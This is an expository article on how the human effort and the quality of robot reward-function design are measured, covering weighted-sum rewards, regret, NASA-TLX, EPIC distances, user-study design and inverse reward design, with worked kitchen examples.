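# Measuring the human cost of writing reward functions, and the quality of what results

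## Writing a reward function for a robot

A reward function assigns a number to what a robot does. The robot's software picks actions that make the total of these numbers as large as possible, so a person states the task by writing the function. The person who writes or tunes it is the designer, who may be an engineer, a student or, in some experiments, a crowdworker recruited online. Engineers in motion planning and control mostly write a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, so their software minimizes the total. Researchers use the word agent for anything that acts on a reward function, such as a robot arm, a simulated car or a video game character.

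Writing a reward function rests on what Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as the "reward hypothesis", which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Murphy adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Even if it is true, it does not help anyone find the right number for a particular task. Somebody has to write the function, usually by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had worked this way. A small body of research measures how much of a person's time and effort writing the function takes, and how well the robot then behaves.

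### From a reward to a movement

Take a robot arm that has to carry a cup across a kitchen. The sequence of states it goes through and actions it takes is its trajectory. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, each step earns a reward R(s, a, s′), which depends on the state before the step, the action, and the state after it. The score of the trajectory is the sum over all steps:

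G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Only this sum counts, but Booth and colleagues found that expert designers tend to ask whether each single step is good or bad. For example, an arm that earns one point for every second near the table scores best by hovering there and never putting the cup down.

A motion planner is a program that searches for a trajectory with a low total cost, using a model of the robot and the room. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a very simple one. It makes randomly changed copies of its current plan, simulates the original and the copies, and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. It repeats this while the robot moves. Planners for arms in cluttered rooms have more parts. The planner in *cuRoboV2-Fast* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) starts from a straight line between start and goal. If that is not enough,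 it grows two branching trees of collision-free positions, one from each end, until they meet. An optimiser then turns the route into a smooth trajectory that the motors are strong enough to follow.

Reinforcement learning, the other common method, takes longer but produces a more general result called a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training repeats two steps. The algorithm lets the current policy act and estimates how much reward it collects, then changes the policy so that it collects more. A robot learning to walk falls over at first, and it falls a great many times in simulation before it walks. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) speed this up by running thousands of simulated robots in parallel.

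### Features and weights

The usual form of a reward function is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature, a measured quantity such as the distance to a person, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses four features for an arm that moves around a table near a person and a vase: how close the hand is to the person's head, to the person's torso and to the vase, and how far it is from the table. Rewards for walking robots often have more than 20 terms, but Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten. Their terms reward the robot for following the commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting its feet to the right height and for every step it takes without falling. They penalise odd postures, crossed feet, a leaning torso and jerky changes of action.

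*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests finding features by listing everything one wants from the task and asking why each item matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, which trip duration in seconds measures well. "Drive smoothly" matters because of the passenger's discomfort, and the only measure the paper can offer for that is a satisfaction score. Some wishes are much easier to measure than others, and a designer cannot give a weight to a wish that has no measurement.

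A weighted sum is a practical form for a reward function, although human wishes are surely more complicated. Shi and Knox repeat Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that linear functions keep the computation manageable, and that any curves or thresholds can go inside the features. In the arm experiment, for example, the vase feature is strong close to the vase and fades with distance. A person can also read a list of weights and see roughly what the function rewards. Ratner and colleagues also cite the designer's convenience and the existence of efficient optimisers.

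There is a further advantage, which Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), in *AMOR*, write out as a line of algebra. Because the reward is linear, the total reward of a behaviour equals the weights multiplied by the totals of the features. Changing the weights therefore puts new prices on the same set of possible movements. It leaves the movements themselves, and their feature totals, as they were. It also follows that multiplying all the weights by ten changes nothing about which movement comes out best. Only the ratios matter, so a function with n weights leaves n − 1 things to decide. (Learning algorithms are touchier than this in practice. Alegre and colleagues rescale their terms before weighting them, because terms of very different sizes make the optimisation harder.)

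### The design loop

Once the features are fixed, the designer works in a loop of choosing weights, running the planner or the training, watching what the robot does, and revising. Ratner and colleagues gave their participants a slider for each weight and let them simulate the arm's trajectory after each change. *PyRoki* (2025), a software toolkit for robot motion, lets users adjust the weights in a web browser and see the motion change immediately. The loop is much the same for learned policies, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that researchers jokingly call it "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method of optimisation. Language models now run the loop as well. They also write mostly weighted sums, and in later rounds they mainly tune the coefficients.

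The robot's behaviour is often the only feedback the designer gets on a reward function. A designer can't tell that a weight of 3 is correct by looking at it, but can see an arm pass too close to somebody's head. The behaviour shows which trajectory scored highest but not by how much, and only in the rooms the designer tried. Bad behaviour also doesn't prove that the reward function is wrong, because a planner can get stuck on a mediocre trajectory and a policy may need more training. Knox and colleagues complain that published results on self-driving cars often leave it unclear whether collisions came from the reward function or from imperfect learning.

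How long each try takes depends mostly on the software. The planner of Sundaralingam and colleagues takes 4.4 milliseconds on average on a fast graphics processor, with the arm carrying a 3 kg load, so a try lasts only the seconds the designer needs to watch the arm move. Seo and colleagues train a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics processor, which is near the fast end for reinforcement learning. The policy of Alegre and colleagues, which makes a simulated character or a robot follow recorded human movements, took about five days to train. If a designer needs 20 tries, the computing takes less than a tenth of a second in the first case, five hours in the second and a hundred days in the third.

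Howell and colleagues argue that researchers should not have to wait minutes or hours after changing a parameter, and they built their tool to show the effect immediately. Alegre and colleagues achieve something similar with reinforcement learning by training a single policy on randomly drawn weights and giving it the weights as an input, so that the designer can set them after training. Tuning the weights for a double pirouette on a two-legged robot took about one day of experiments, and they conclude that retraining for each change would have been infeasible. This comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because a policy that has to handle every possible weighting is harder to train, and ordinary training with fixed weights converged faster in their own tests. But even if retraining took half a day per try instead of five, tuning the pirouette that way would still have been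 slow.

With a fast planner, the designer is busy the whole time, and the session lasts only as long as it takes to look at the results and decide what to change. During a five-day training run, the designer can go home. Tuning times from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless we know how much of each was spent waiting.

### Two kitchens

A small example shows why the loop can take many turns even with only two weights. A robot has to cross a kitchen, and its designer has written this cost function:

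cost = path length + v (if the arm passes near a vase) + p (if it passes near a person)

Path length has a fixed weight of 1, so v and p are the units of extra distance worth travelling to avoid a vase and a person, respectively.

In kitchen A, the short route has length 4 and passes the vase, while a detour of length 6 passes nothing. The designer wants the robot to take the detour. If v is the penalty for passing the vase, the short route totals 4 + v and the detour totals 6, so v must be more than 2. In kitchen B, two routes have the same length, say 5. One passes the vase and the other passes the person, and the designer would rather risk the vase. If p is the penalty for passing the person, the totals are 5 + v and 5 + p, so p must be more than v.

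The designer starts with v = 1 and p = 2, which looks sensible, since people matter more than vases.

| Weights | Kitchen A: short route / detour | Result in A | Kitchen B: past the vase / past the person | Result in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1, p = 2 | 5 / 6 | short route, wrong | 6 / 7 | past the vase, right |
| v = 3, p = 2 | 7 / 6 | detour, right | 8 / 7 | past the person, wrong |
| v = 3, p = 4 | 7 / 6 | detour, right | 8 / 9 | past the vase, right |

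At first, the robot behaves correctly in kitchen B but not in kitchen A. Raising v to 3 fixes A but breaks B, because the vase now counts for more than the person. Raising p to 4 fixes both. Ratner and colleagues describe this experience as the frustrating part of reward design, because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment spoils it in another.

They call the set of all weights that produce the desired trajectory in an environment its feasible set. For kitchen A, this is every pair with v above 2, whatever p is, and for kitchen B, it is every pair with p above v. It is easy to find a pair in either set, but the designer needs one in both, with p above v and v above 2. Adding more kitchens can only shrink that region or leave it unchanged.

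The feedback in this example comes in jumps. If the designer moves v from 1 to 1.5, the robot does the same thing in both kitchens, and the designer may conclude that the slider does nothing. When v passes 2, the route in A changes, and so does the route in B if p is still 2. Once both kitchens look right, the display gives the designer no reason to keep adjusting the weights. The weights v = 3 and p = 4 produce the same two routes as v = 3 and p = 6, or v = 2.1 and p = 50.

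### True and proxy reward

That last point matters as soon as the robot leaves the two kitchens. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the function the designer writes down, from the true reward, which would capture exactly what the designer wants. The true reward is normally unknown. Ratner and colleagues say the designer knows it only "implicitly". People can recognise a good route when they see one, but they don't have a value of p in mind. The designer tries out the proxy in the training environments, and the robot later has to act on it in new ones, called the test environments.

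Kitchens A and B were training environments. Suppose the robot is now in a kitchen C, where a route of length 5 passes a person and a detour of length 10 passes nothing. With p = 4, the short route has a total penalty of 9 and the detour 10, so the robot goes past the person. If the designer would have wanted the detour here, the true p is above 5, which means the proxy was wrong all along and the designer could not have discovered this from kitchens A and B.

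A test environment can also contain something the proxy has no penalty for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that must reach a target and should keep to dirt paths and off the grass. Its designer never thought of lava, because there was none in training. The proxy therefore does not penalise lava, and the robot drives straight through it in the test environment. Better tuning of the grass and dirt weights would not have helped.

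A real product can always encounter an environment in which its reward function was never tested. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a self-driving car engineer who picks some typical traffic scenes, finds a reward that works in all of them, and revises it each time a new scene makes it fail. Some failures appear only after the car is on the road, when it meets a road layout that nobody foresaw. Sometimes the proxy reward doesn't closely match the intended behavior even in the environment it was written for. *A Bird's-Eye View* reports that a simulated humanoid can earn a high score on a standard benchmark's walking reward by hopping while facing backwards. Anyone watching the humanoid would see the problem, but it can't be detected from the score alone.

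Researchers evaluating a way of writing rewards need to measure how much effort it takes and how good the resulting reward is, especially in kitchens the designer never saw. Effort includes the time, the number of attempts and the frustration involved in tuning, and researchers can measure it by timing the sessions and handing out workload questionnaires. The natural measure of quality is regret, the true reward lost by acting on the proxy reward. Computing regret requires the true reward, which in ordinary work nobody has written down.

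## How effort and quality are measured

### Time and revisions

The simplest way to measure effort is to time people. Ratner and colleagues recorded how long each participant took to tune the sliders. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) timed people choosing between ready-made reward functions. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) timed people filling in a table of scores for a robot's actions.

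Measured times cover only the work that researchers chose to time, so they can leave out training and preparation. He and Dragan gave their experts 10 minutes to get used to the features before the design task began, and Rani and colleagues showed a demonstration video before the test. If one method takes ten minutes to learn and another takes one, times measured after the training don't include that difference. Muslimani and colleagues helped their participants with a score that requires an expert to rank 12 trajectories first, and they acknowledge that their times leave out the work of producing such a ranking.

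Waiting for training distorts the measured time in the other direction. Counting revisions avoids this, because the count doesn't depend on the speed of the computer. But a revision can be a small change to one slider or an afternoon spent working out which feature is missing, and people try more things when each try takes a second. The designer in the two kitchens needed three tries, but could have worked out suitable weights on paper first and needed only one.

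### NASA-TLX

Work can feel hard even when it takes little time. To measure this, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people answer during a task or just after it. Hart and Staveland's 1988 paper, *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, reviewed ten workload-related factors that people had rated in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. The questionnaire has six scales, each running from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The table gives invented answers from someone who has just spent half an hour tuning an arm.

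| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | how much thinking and looking the task took | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | how much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | how much time pressure they felt | 30 | 1 |
| Performance | how well they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 50 | 2 |
| Effort | how hard they had to work to do that well | 60 | 3 |
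| Frustration | how insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt | 80 | 5 |

In the original scoring, the person also goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that is closer to their own idea of workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it, and the overall score is the weighted average:

(4×70 + 0×10 + 1×30 + 2×50 + 3×60 + 5×80) / 15 = 66

The unweighted version, known as raw TLX, is the plain average of the six ratings, here 300 / 6 = 50.

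The weights were meant to reduce disagreement between raters, but *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that researchers often skip them, sometimes to save time. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, looked at 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and she left the choice to the researcher. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, describe the raw version as the recommended one. Either is defensible, but readers need to know which was used, since the same answers produced scores of 66 and 50 above. In a sample of 75 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, Babaei and colleagues found 14 that reported using the raw version and two that reported the weighted one. Most of the others gave too little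 detail to tell. Studies of reward design also change the form. Muslimani and colleagues used scales from 1 to 7 and added three questions, while Rani and colleagues used scales from 0 to 20, so their scores can't be compared directly.

Even within one study, a difference in scores is hard to interpret. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a score of 80 doesn't indicate a third more work than a score of 60. They also mention two samples of people who only waited and still averaged 12.0 and 14.8, so waiting for a training run would probably register as some workload too.

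Babaei and colleagues' own experiment is more worrying. They had 98 people type with either an easy or a hard version of an unfamiliar on-screen keyboard. The hard version took about twice as many steps per letter (11.8 against 5.6), but its users gave an average score of 48, against 52 for the easy version. The hard version should have scored higher, though the difference could easily be chance. They think one reason may be that each person used only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

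Researchers also disagree about whether to report the six scales separately. Hart considers separate ratings a strength because they help designers find the source of a problem. Babaei and colleagues object that the scales were chosen for their correlation with overall workload, and that it is a mistake to treat them as its dimensions. Hart's advice seems better for reward design. Physical demand hardly changes when somebody drags a slider, yet it makes up a sixth of the raw score, and the average can hide a large change in frustration.

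### Ease-of-use ratings

Ratner and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire instead. Participants rated six statements about each way of working: that it was easy, that it was harder, that it was fast, that it took fewer runs, that it was frustrating, and that they went back and forth between slider values a lot. The answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97, a measure of how closely the answers to different questions rise and fall together. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. Babaei and colleagues measured 0.74 for NASA-TLX. The original NASA-TLX report included no reliability figure, according to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025).

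An alpha of 0.97 justifies averaging the six answers into one score. It also suggests that participants barely distinguished speed from ease or frustration, so the average may mostly measure overall liking. Because the questionnaire is specific to one study, its scores can't be compared with those from other studies.

Some researchers ask which method people preferred. Muslimani and colleagues had participants vote for the least mentally demanding condition, and Rani and colleagues asked which of two ways of stating a task was easier and more intuitive. A vote shows which method people prefer, but not how strongly. People may also prefer a method that leads them to write worse reward functions. Hart similarly notes that NASA-TLX ratings may or may not correlate with performance, because doing well at a difficult task can take a lot of work.

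### Regret

Regret, the true reward lost to the proxy, is a difference between two scores:

regret = R(best trajectory; true reward) − R(trajectory chosen under the proxy; true reward)

Both terms use the true reward, and the proxy only determines which trajectory the robot takes. Regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the robot does as well as it could have with the true reward.

Suppose the true weights in the kitchen example are v = 3 and p = 4, and the designer settles on v = 5 and p = 6. In kitchen A, the proxy gives the short route a total penalty of 9 and the detour 6, so the robot takes the detour. In kitchen B, the total penalty is 10 for passing the vase and 11 for passing the person, so the robot passes the vase. Both choices are also best under the true weights, so the regret is zero in both kitchens.

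In kitchen D, the short route has length 4 and passes the vase, and the detour has length 7.5 and passes nothing. The proxy reward is −(4 + 5) = −9 for the short route and −7.5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The true reward for the short route is −(4 + 3) = −7, and the detour's is still −7.5, so the regret is −7 − (−7.5) = 0.5.

Weights that look worse can have less regret. With v = 2.1 and p = 50, the robot takes the short route in kitchen D and has no regret there, although 50 is far from 4. In kitchen C, it takes the detour, which has a true cost of 10, instead of passing the person, which has a true cost of 9, so its regret is 1. A researcher who tested only in kitchen D would have missed this mistake. Ratner and colleagues therefore computed regret on 100 randomly generated environments that were not in the training set.

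Averaging regret over many environments can hide a rare but serious failure. A regret of 0.5 in each of 100 kitchens has the same average as a regret of 50 in one kitchen and none in the others, even though the robot may have hit somebody in that one kitchen. Regret also has no natural unit, since multiplying the true reward by ten multiplies every regret by ten without changing the task. A study can report that one method led to half the regret of another, but its raw numbers are hard to compare with those from a different task.

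### Task metrics, behaviour checks and ratings

Some tasks have a measure of success that everyone accepts, called a task metric, which researchers keep separate from the reward that the agent trains on. Muslimani and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated world in which an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. This metric stays the same whether the designer rewards eating, drinking or any combination of hunger and thirst.

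Scoring a reward function this way requires training an agent on it, and a low score may only reflect poor training. Muslimani and colleagues averaged results over 540 runs per reward function, using three learning algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds. Averaging makes lucky or unlucky runs matter much less, but so many runs are feasible only because the world is tiny. A task metric also has to be something one can count, and a metric that captured everything the designer wanted from a household robot would already be the true reward.

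A behaviour check measures only whether the agent did a particular thing. Rani and colleagues showed participants a video of the behaviour they wanted, computed the best behaviour under each participant's rewards, and marked the rewards correct if the two matched. This method marks a near miss and a disaster as equally wrong. It also needs a rule for ties. With v = 2 in kitchen A, both routes cost 6, so the robot may or may not take the detour. Rani and colleagues classed rewards separately as "underspecified" when the wanted behaviour was among the best but other behaviours scored just as well. Other checks detect faults, such as the collisions and other violations that He and Dragan counted.

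People can judge what the checks miss. He and Dragan's experts watched the driving that their own reward functions produced and rated it from 1 to 7. A rating can reflect problems such as a car following too closely or barely avoiding a crash. However, some raters are stricter than others, and people may rate their own work higher than a stranger would.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers can also compare two reward functions directly, without running a robot. Subtracting one function's values from the other's can mislead, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out. Multiplying a reward by a large constant gives a reward that is numerically far from the original, though both rank all policies identically. A reward of almost zero is very close to its negative, though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

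*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to deal with such cases. It ignores differences that can't change the best policy. These include differences in scale, a constant added to every step of a task that never ends, and potential shaping, which designers add to help an agent learn faster. In potential shaping, the designer gives each state a value, and the agent gains reward for moving to a higher-valued state and loses it for moving back. Over a whole trajectory, these gains and losses cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state.

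The computation has two steps. The first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping makes state s look more valuable, it lowers the reward for leaving s, and the formula adds the same amount back. The second step takes a large sample of possible moves and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

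D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 when the rewards agree perfectly, 0.5 when the correlation is 0.5, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between two rewards guarantees a small regret, even in environments that nobody has tested. For finite environments, the regret of acting on one reward instead of the other is at most 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is larger when the sample of moves misses places the agent goes. K is at least 1, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is at least 1,600 times ‖R‖ times D, and D has to be tiny for the bound to be useful. A large distance does not guarantee a large regret. If the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next, every policy earns the same and regret is zero, however different the two rewards are.

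Later papers found more problems with EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on moves unlike any in its training data, where its values are unreliable. Skalse and colleagues showed that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret under their definition, which considers all pairs of policies and not only the best ones. Their STARC distances give both bounds but depend on how the environment works, which EPIC was designed to avoid. The choice therefore depends on whether one knows where the robot will be used.

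All of these distances compare two rewards, so judging a designer's proxy requires the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. As a partial substitute, they suggest grouping reward functions produced by different methods, reasoning that a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. This helps against individual mistakes, but it would not have helped in the lava example, because every designer working in a world without lava would have forgotten to account for it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues uses a person's ranking of trajectories instead of a true reward.

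### Finding something to measure against

An experiment on reward design therefore has to supply a standard that ordinary work lacks. In the hidden-target method, the researchers write a reward function and treat it as the true one. They compute the trajectory it produces and show this to participants without revealing the weights. Participants then try to write a reward that produces the same movement. Ratner and colleagues did this in simple grid worlds and with the robot arm. Because they had the hidden weights, they could calculate regret exactly.

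Participants are given a target, so they skip the part of the job where they would have to decide how close to a person's head is too close. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that they wanted to control for different interpretations of the task. The scores have a less obvious problem. A participant whose targets in kitchens A and B came from v = 3 and p = 4 can match both by answering v = 5 and p = 6. Nothing on the screen indicates that the hidden weights are better, yet kitchen D adds 0.5 to this participant's regret. Some of the regret in such a study therefore comes from the choice of training environments, and even a perfect participant could avoid it only by luck.

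An agreed task metric allows more freedom, since any behaviour that scores well is acceptable. Muslimani and colleagues told participants that they were working with a domain expert, but generated the expert's ranking from the Hungry-Thirsty metric. Participants still had to satisfy someone else, though one who was perfectly consistent, unlike real experts.

He and Dragan instead asked robotics experts to make a simulated car drive the way they themselves preferred. This is much closer to real work, but regret can't be calculated because each of the 14 experts may have a different true reward, and none of these rewards is written down. The researchers had to rely on checks and ratings instead. More natural tasks leave weaker measures of quality, and so far no study design has avoided this problem.

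### When the designer stops

If participants may stop when they are satisfied, both effort and quality depend on when they stop. Suppose they spend five minutes with one tool and end with an average regret of 0.5, and spend ten minutes with another and end with 0.3. The first tool may be faster, or people may only have thought they were done sooner. Many different weights look right in kitchens A and B, so people can easily be satisfied too early. Unless one tool is better on both measures, choosing between them requires deciding how many extra minutes a given reduction in regret is worth, which differs between a toy and a surgical robot.

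Researchers can fix the effort instead. He and Dragan gave every expert four rounds of design with each method. A study that fixes the number of tries or the session length can show that one method produces better results, but not that it would have saved anyone work. Fixing the number of tries does not completely fix the effort, because people can still think longer about each one. Scoring the reward after every revision, and not just the last one, would show how quality grows with effort under each method and whether people stopped while they were still improving.

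### Comparing people and methods

Some people tune sliders twice as fast as others, so some studies have each participant use every method and compare that person's results across methods. This is a within-subjects design. In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one method, and researchers need many more participants to separate differences between people from differences between methods. Rani and colleagues combined the two designs. Half of their 30 main participants wrote specifications and half predicted behaviour from them, but everyone worked with both goals and rewards.

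When each participant uses both methods, the order can affect the results. People may do better with the second method because they learned from the first, or worse because they are tired. In their grid-world study, Ratner and colleagues always put their new method first and remarked that this may have slightly disadvantaged it. That is plausible if learning is stronger than fatigue, but the data cannot separate the two. After a pilot of their arm study showed strong learning effects, they switched to counterbalancing, in which different participants use the methods in different orders. Learning then helps both methods about equally on average, but it still adds noise. Counterbalancing also doesn't fully work if practice with one method helps people more with the other than the reverse.

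Experts are hard to recruit, so studies with them are small. Muslimani and colleagues, for example, had 11 participants. Suppose that two methods are equally good and each of ten people does better with one of them by chance. The probability that at least nine of the ten do better with the same method is about 2%, and the probability that at least eight do is about 11%, so at least nine must agree to meet the usual 5% standard. Tests that use the size of each difference can be somewhat more sensitive, but a sample of ten still reliably detects only large and consistent effects.

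Small studies also tend to measure many things. With ten independent measures and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the 5% level. Muslimani and colleagues applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence from each test when there are several. A different problem arises when one person gives several answers. Rani and colleagues' comparison of prediction times treats 15 people's answers in three tasks as 45 separate pairs. If a person who is slow with rewards in one task is slow with them in all three, the data provide less evidence than 45 independent pairs would.

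When a small study finds no significant difference between methods, the methods may still differ. For example, Muslimani and colleagues found no significant difference in time, even though one condition took about twice as long as another on average.

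## Theory: a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants

A robot normally treats the designer's final weights as exact, even though many other weights would have looked just as good in the kitchens the designer tried. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the written function, or proxy, as evidence about the true reward. The method uses the proxy and the training environment to infer a probability for each possible true reward, because the proxy alone doesn't determine which one is right.

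### A model of the designer

Working backwards requires a model of how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it makes the robot behave well in the training environment, judged by the true reward:

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × R(proxy's behaviour; true reward)) / Z(true reward)

R is the true reward of the trajectory that the robot takes when it acts on the proxy. Z is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities of all possible proxies add up to 1. β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. If β is 0, all proxies are equally likely, as if the designer had set the sliders at random. If β is very large, the designer almost always chooses a proxy that produces the best behaviour. In kitchen A with a true v of 3, the detour costs 6 and the short route 7, so a proxy that produces the detour is e^β times as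 likely as one that produces the short route. That is 2.7 times for β = 1 and about 150 times for β = 5. These figures depend on the units of the reward, since multiplying all the true weights by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

In this model, the more reward a mistake would lose, the less likely the designer is to make it. Psychologists and economists use the same formula for other human choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it by assuming that a person's choices come within a certain distance of the best reward on average and are otherwise as random as possible. They also show that the formula covers demonstrations, physical corrections and switching the robot off, so a written reward is one kind of evidence among several.

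The proxy enters the formula only through the behaviour it produces, so the weights v = 3 and p = 4 count as the same evidence as v = 3 and p = 6. If the training environment has no lava, a proxy with a lava penalty also counts the same as one without. This protects a designer who forgot about lava, but it also means the formula ignores a penalty that a designer added in anticipation of lava.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulate a speaker who advises a mushroom picker, either about the current patch or about patches the picker will meet later. A listener that wrongly assumed the speaker was thinking ahead did worse than one that took the advice literally. Inferring how far ahead the speaker was thinking, along with the reward, reduced this risk.

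### The normalising integral

When weights can take any value, Z is an integral over every proxy w that the designer could have written:

Z(true reward) = ∫ exp(β × R(behaviour under w; true reward)) dw

Without Z, the method would favour true rewards under which everything scores well. In kitchen B, passing the vase incurs a penalty of 6 if the true weights are (1, 2) and 8 if they are (3, 4). At β = 1, the exponential alone would make (1, 2) look e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, merely because its penalties are smaller. But the penalty for passing the person is also 2 smaller under (1, 2), so Z is larger by the same factor and the advantage cancels.

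The integral is hard to compute because the planner has to run for every proxy to find out what the robot would do. Four sliders with 20 positions each give 160,000 proxies, which would take about 12 minutes at the 4.4 milliseconds per plan of the fast arm planner described earlier. Twenty weights with ten positions each would take about 14 billion years at the same speed. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) save some work by storing the trajectories for each proxy and reusing them for every candidate true reward, but the planner still has to compute them once.

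Sampling makes the problem manageable. Ratner and colleagues draw N proxies at random, plan with each, and replace the integral with an average:

Z(true reward) ≈ (1/N) × Σ exp(β × R(behaviour under wᵢ; true reward))

A small sample of proxies can distort the estimate. Suppose half of all proxies produce the detour in kitchen A. If the designer's proxy is one of them, v = 3 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as v = 1. But if seven of ten sampled proxies happen to produce the detour, the estimated ratio falls to 1.9.

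Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried replacing the integral over proxies with one over trajectories. This amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the proxy's behaviour β times, then applying standard methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations. β is higher for a more trusted designer.

The possible true rewards are also infinite in number, so Ratner and colleagues sample them using the Metropolis algorithm. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the weights and accepts it if the new weights are more probable. If they are less probable, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of their probability to that of the current weights. Over time, it samples each region of the weight space in proportion to its probability. Any factor common to all candidates cancels in the ratio, but Z differs between candidates, so the algorithm needs a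 new estimate of Z for each one.

### One proxy for each environment

In 2018, Ratner and colleagues extended the method to independent design, in which the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment. Write θ for the true reward and w₁ to w_N for the proxies. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | w₁, …, w_N) ∝ P(w₁, …, w_N | θ) × P(θ)

where P(θ), the prior, is the probability of θ before anyone has seen a proxy. The middle term is awkward, because the designer's choice in one environment could depend on the choices in all the others. Ratner and colleagues assume that it doesn't: given the true reward, each proxy depends only on its own environment. The middle term then splits into a product:

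P(θ | w₁, …, w_N) ∝ P(w₁ | θ) × P(w₂ | θ) × … × P(w_N | θ) × P(θ)

Take the two kitchens with β = 1 and three equally likely candidates for the true (v, p): (3, 4), (3, 2) and (1, 2). The designer's proxy for kitchen A produces the detour, and the proxy for kitchen B sends the arm past the vase. If both sliders run from 0 to 4, exactly half of all settings produce each route in each kitchen. Under a true v of 3, the probability that the designer ends up with the detour in A is then

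e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷) = 0.73

and the other entries in the table follow in the same way.

| Candidate (v, p) | Detour in A | Past the vase in B | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| (3, 2) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| (1, 2) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The last column, the posterior, is each product divided by the sum of all three. Its mean is about v = 2.58 and p = 3.15, which gives the right route in both kitchens. Neither proxy has to work in both kitchens itself. For example, the designer could have written (3, 2) for A and (1, 2) for B, each of which fails in the other kitchen. Averaging those two proxies would give (2, 2), which leaves a tie in both kitchens.

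The example is easier for the method than a real task would be. Before the method uses any evidence, the three candidates average (2.33, 2.67), and those weights already give the right routes. The evidence only moves the mean further from the point where the routes would change.

Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to joint design by treating the single proxy as if the designer had chosen it once in each environment. A joint proxy of (3, 4) produces the same two routes as the separate proxies above, so it leads to the same posterior. Under this theory, separate proxies carry no extra information when both methods produce the right behaviour in every environment, so independent design can do better only by making it easier for people to write proxies that produce that behaviour.

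### Planning with the posterior

A robot needs a rule for choosing actions from a table of probabilities. Ratner and colleagues choose the trajectory with the highest expected true reward. When the reward is a weighted sum, this is the same as planning with the mean weights, so an ordinary planner is enough. In simulations by He and Dragan, the posterior mean from their method also did better than the designer's raw proxy.

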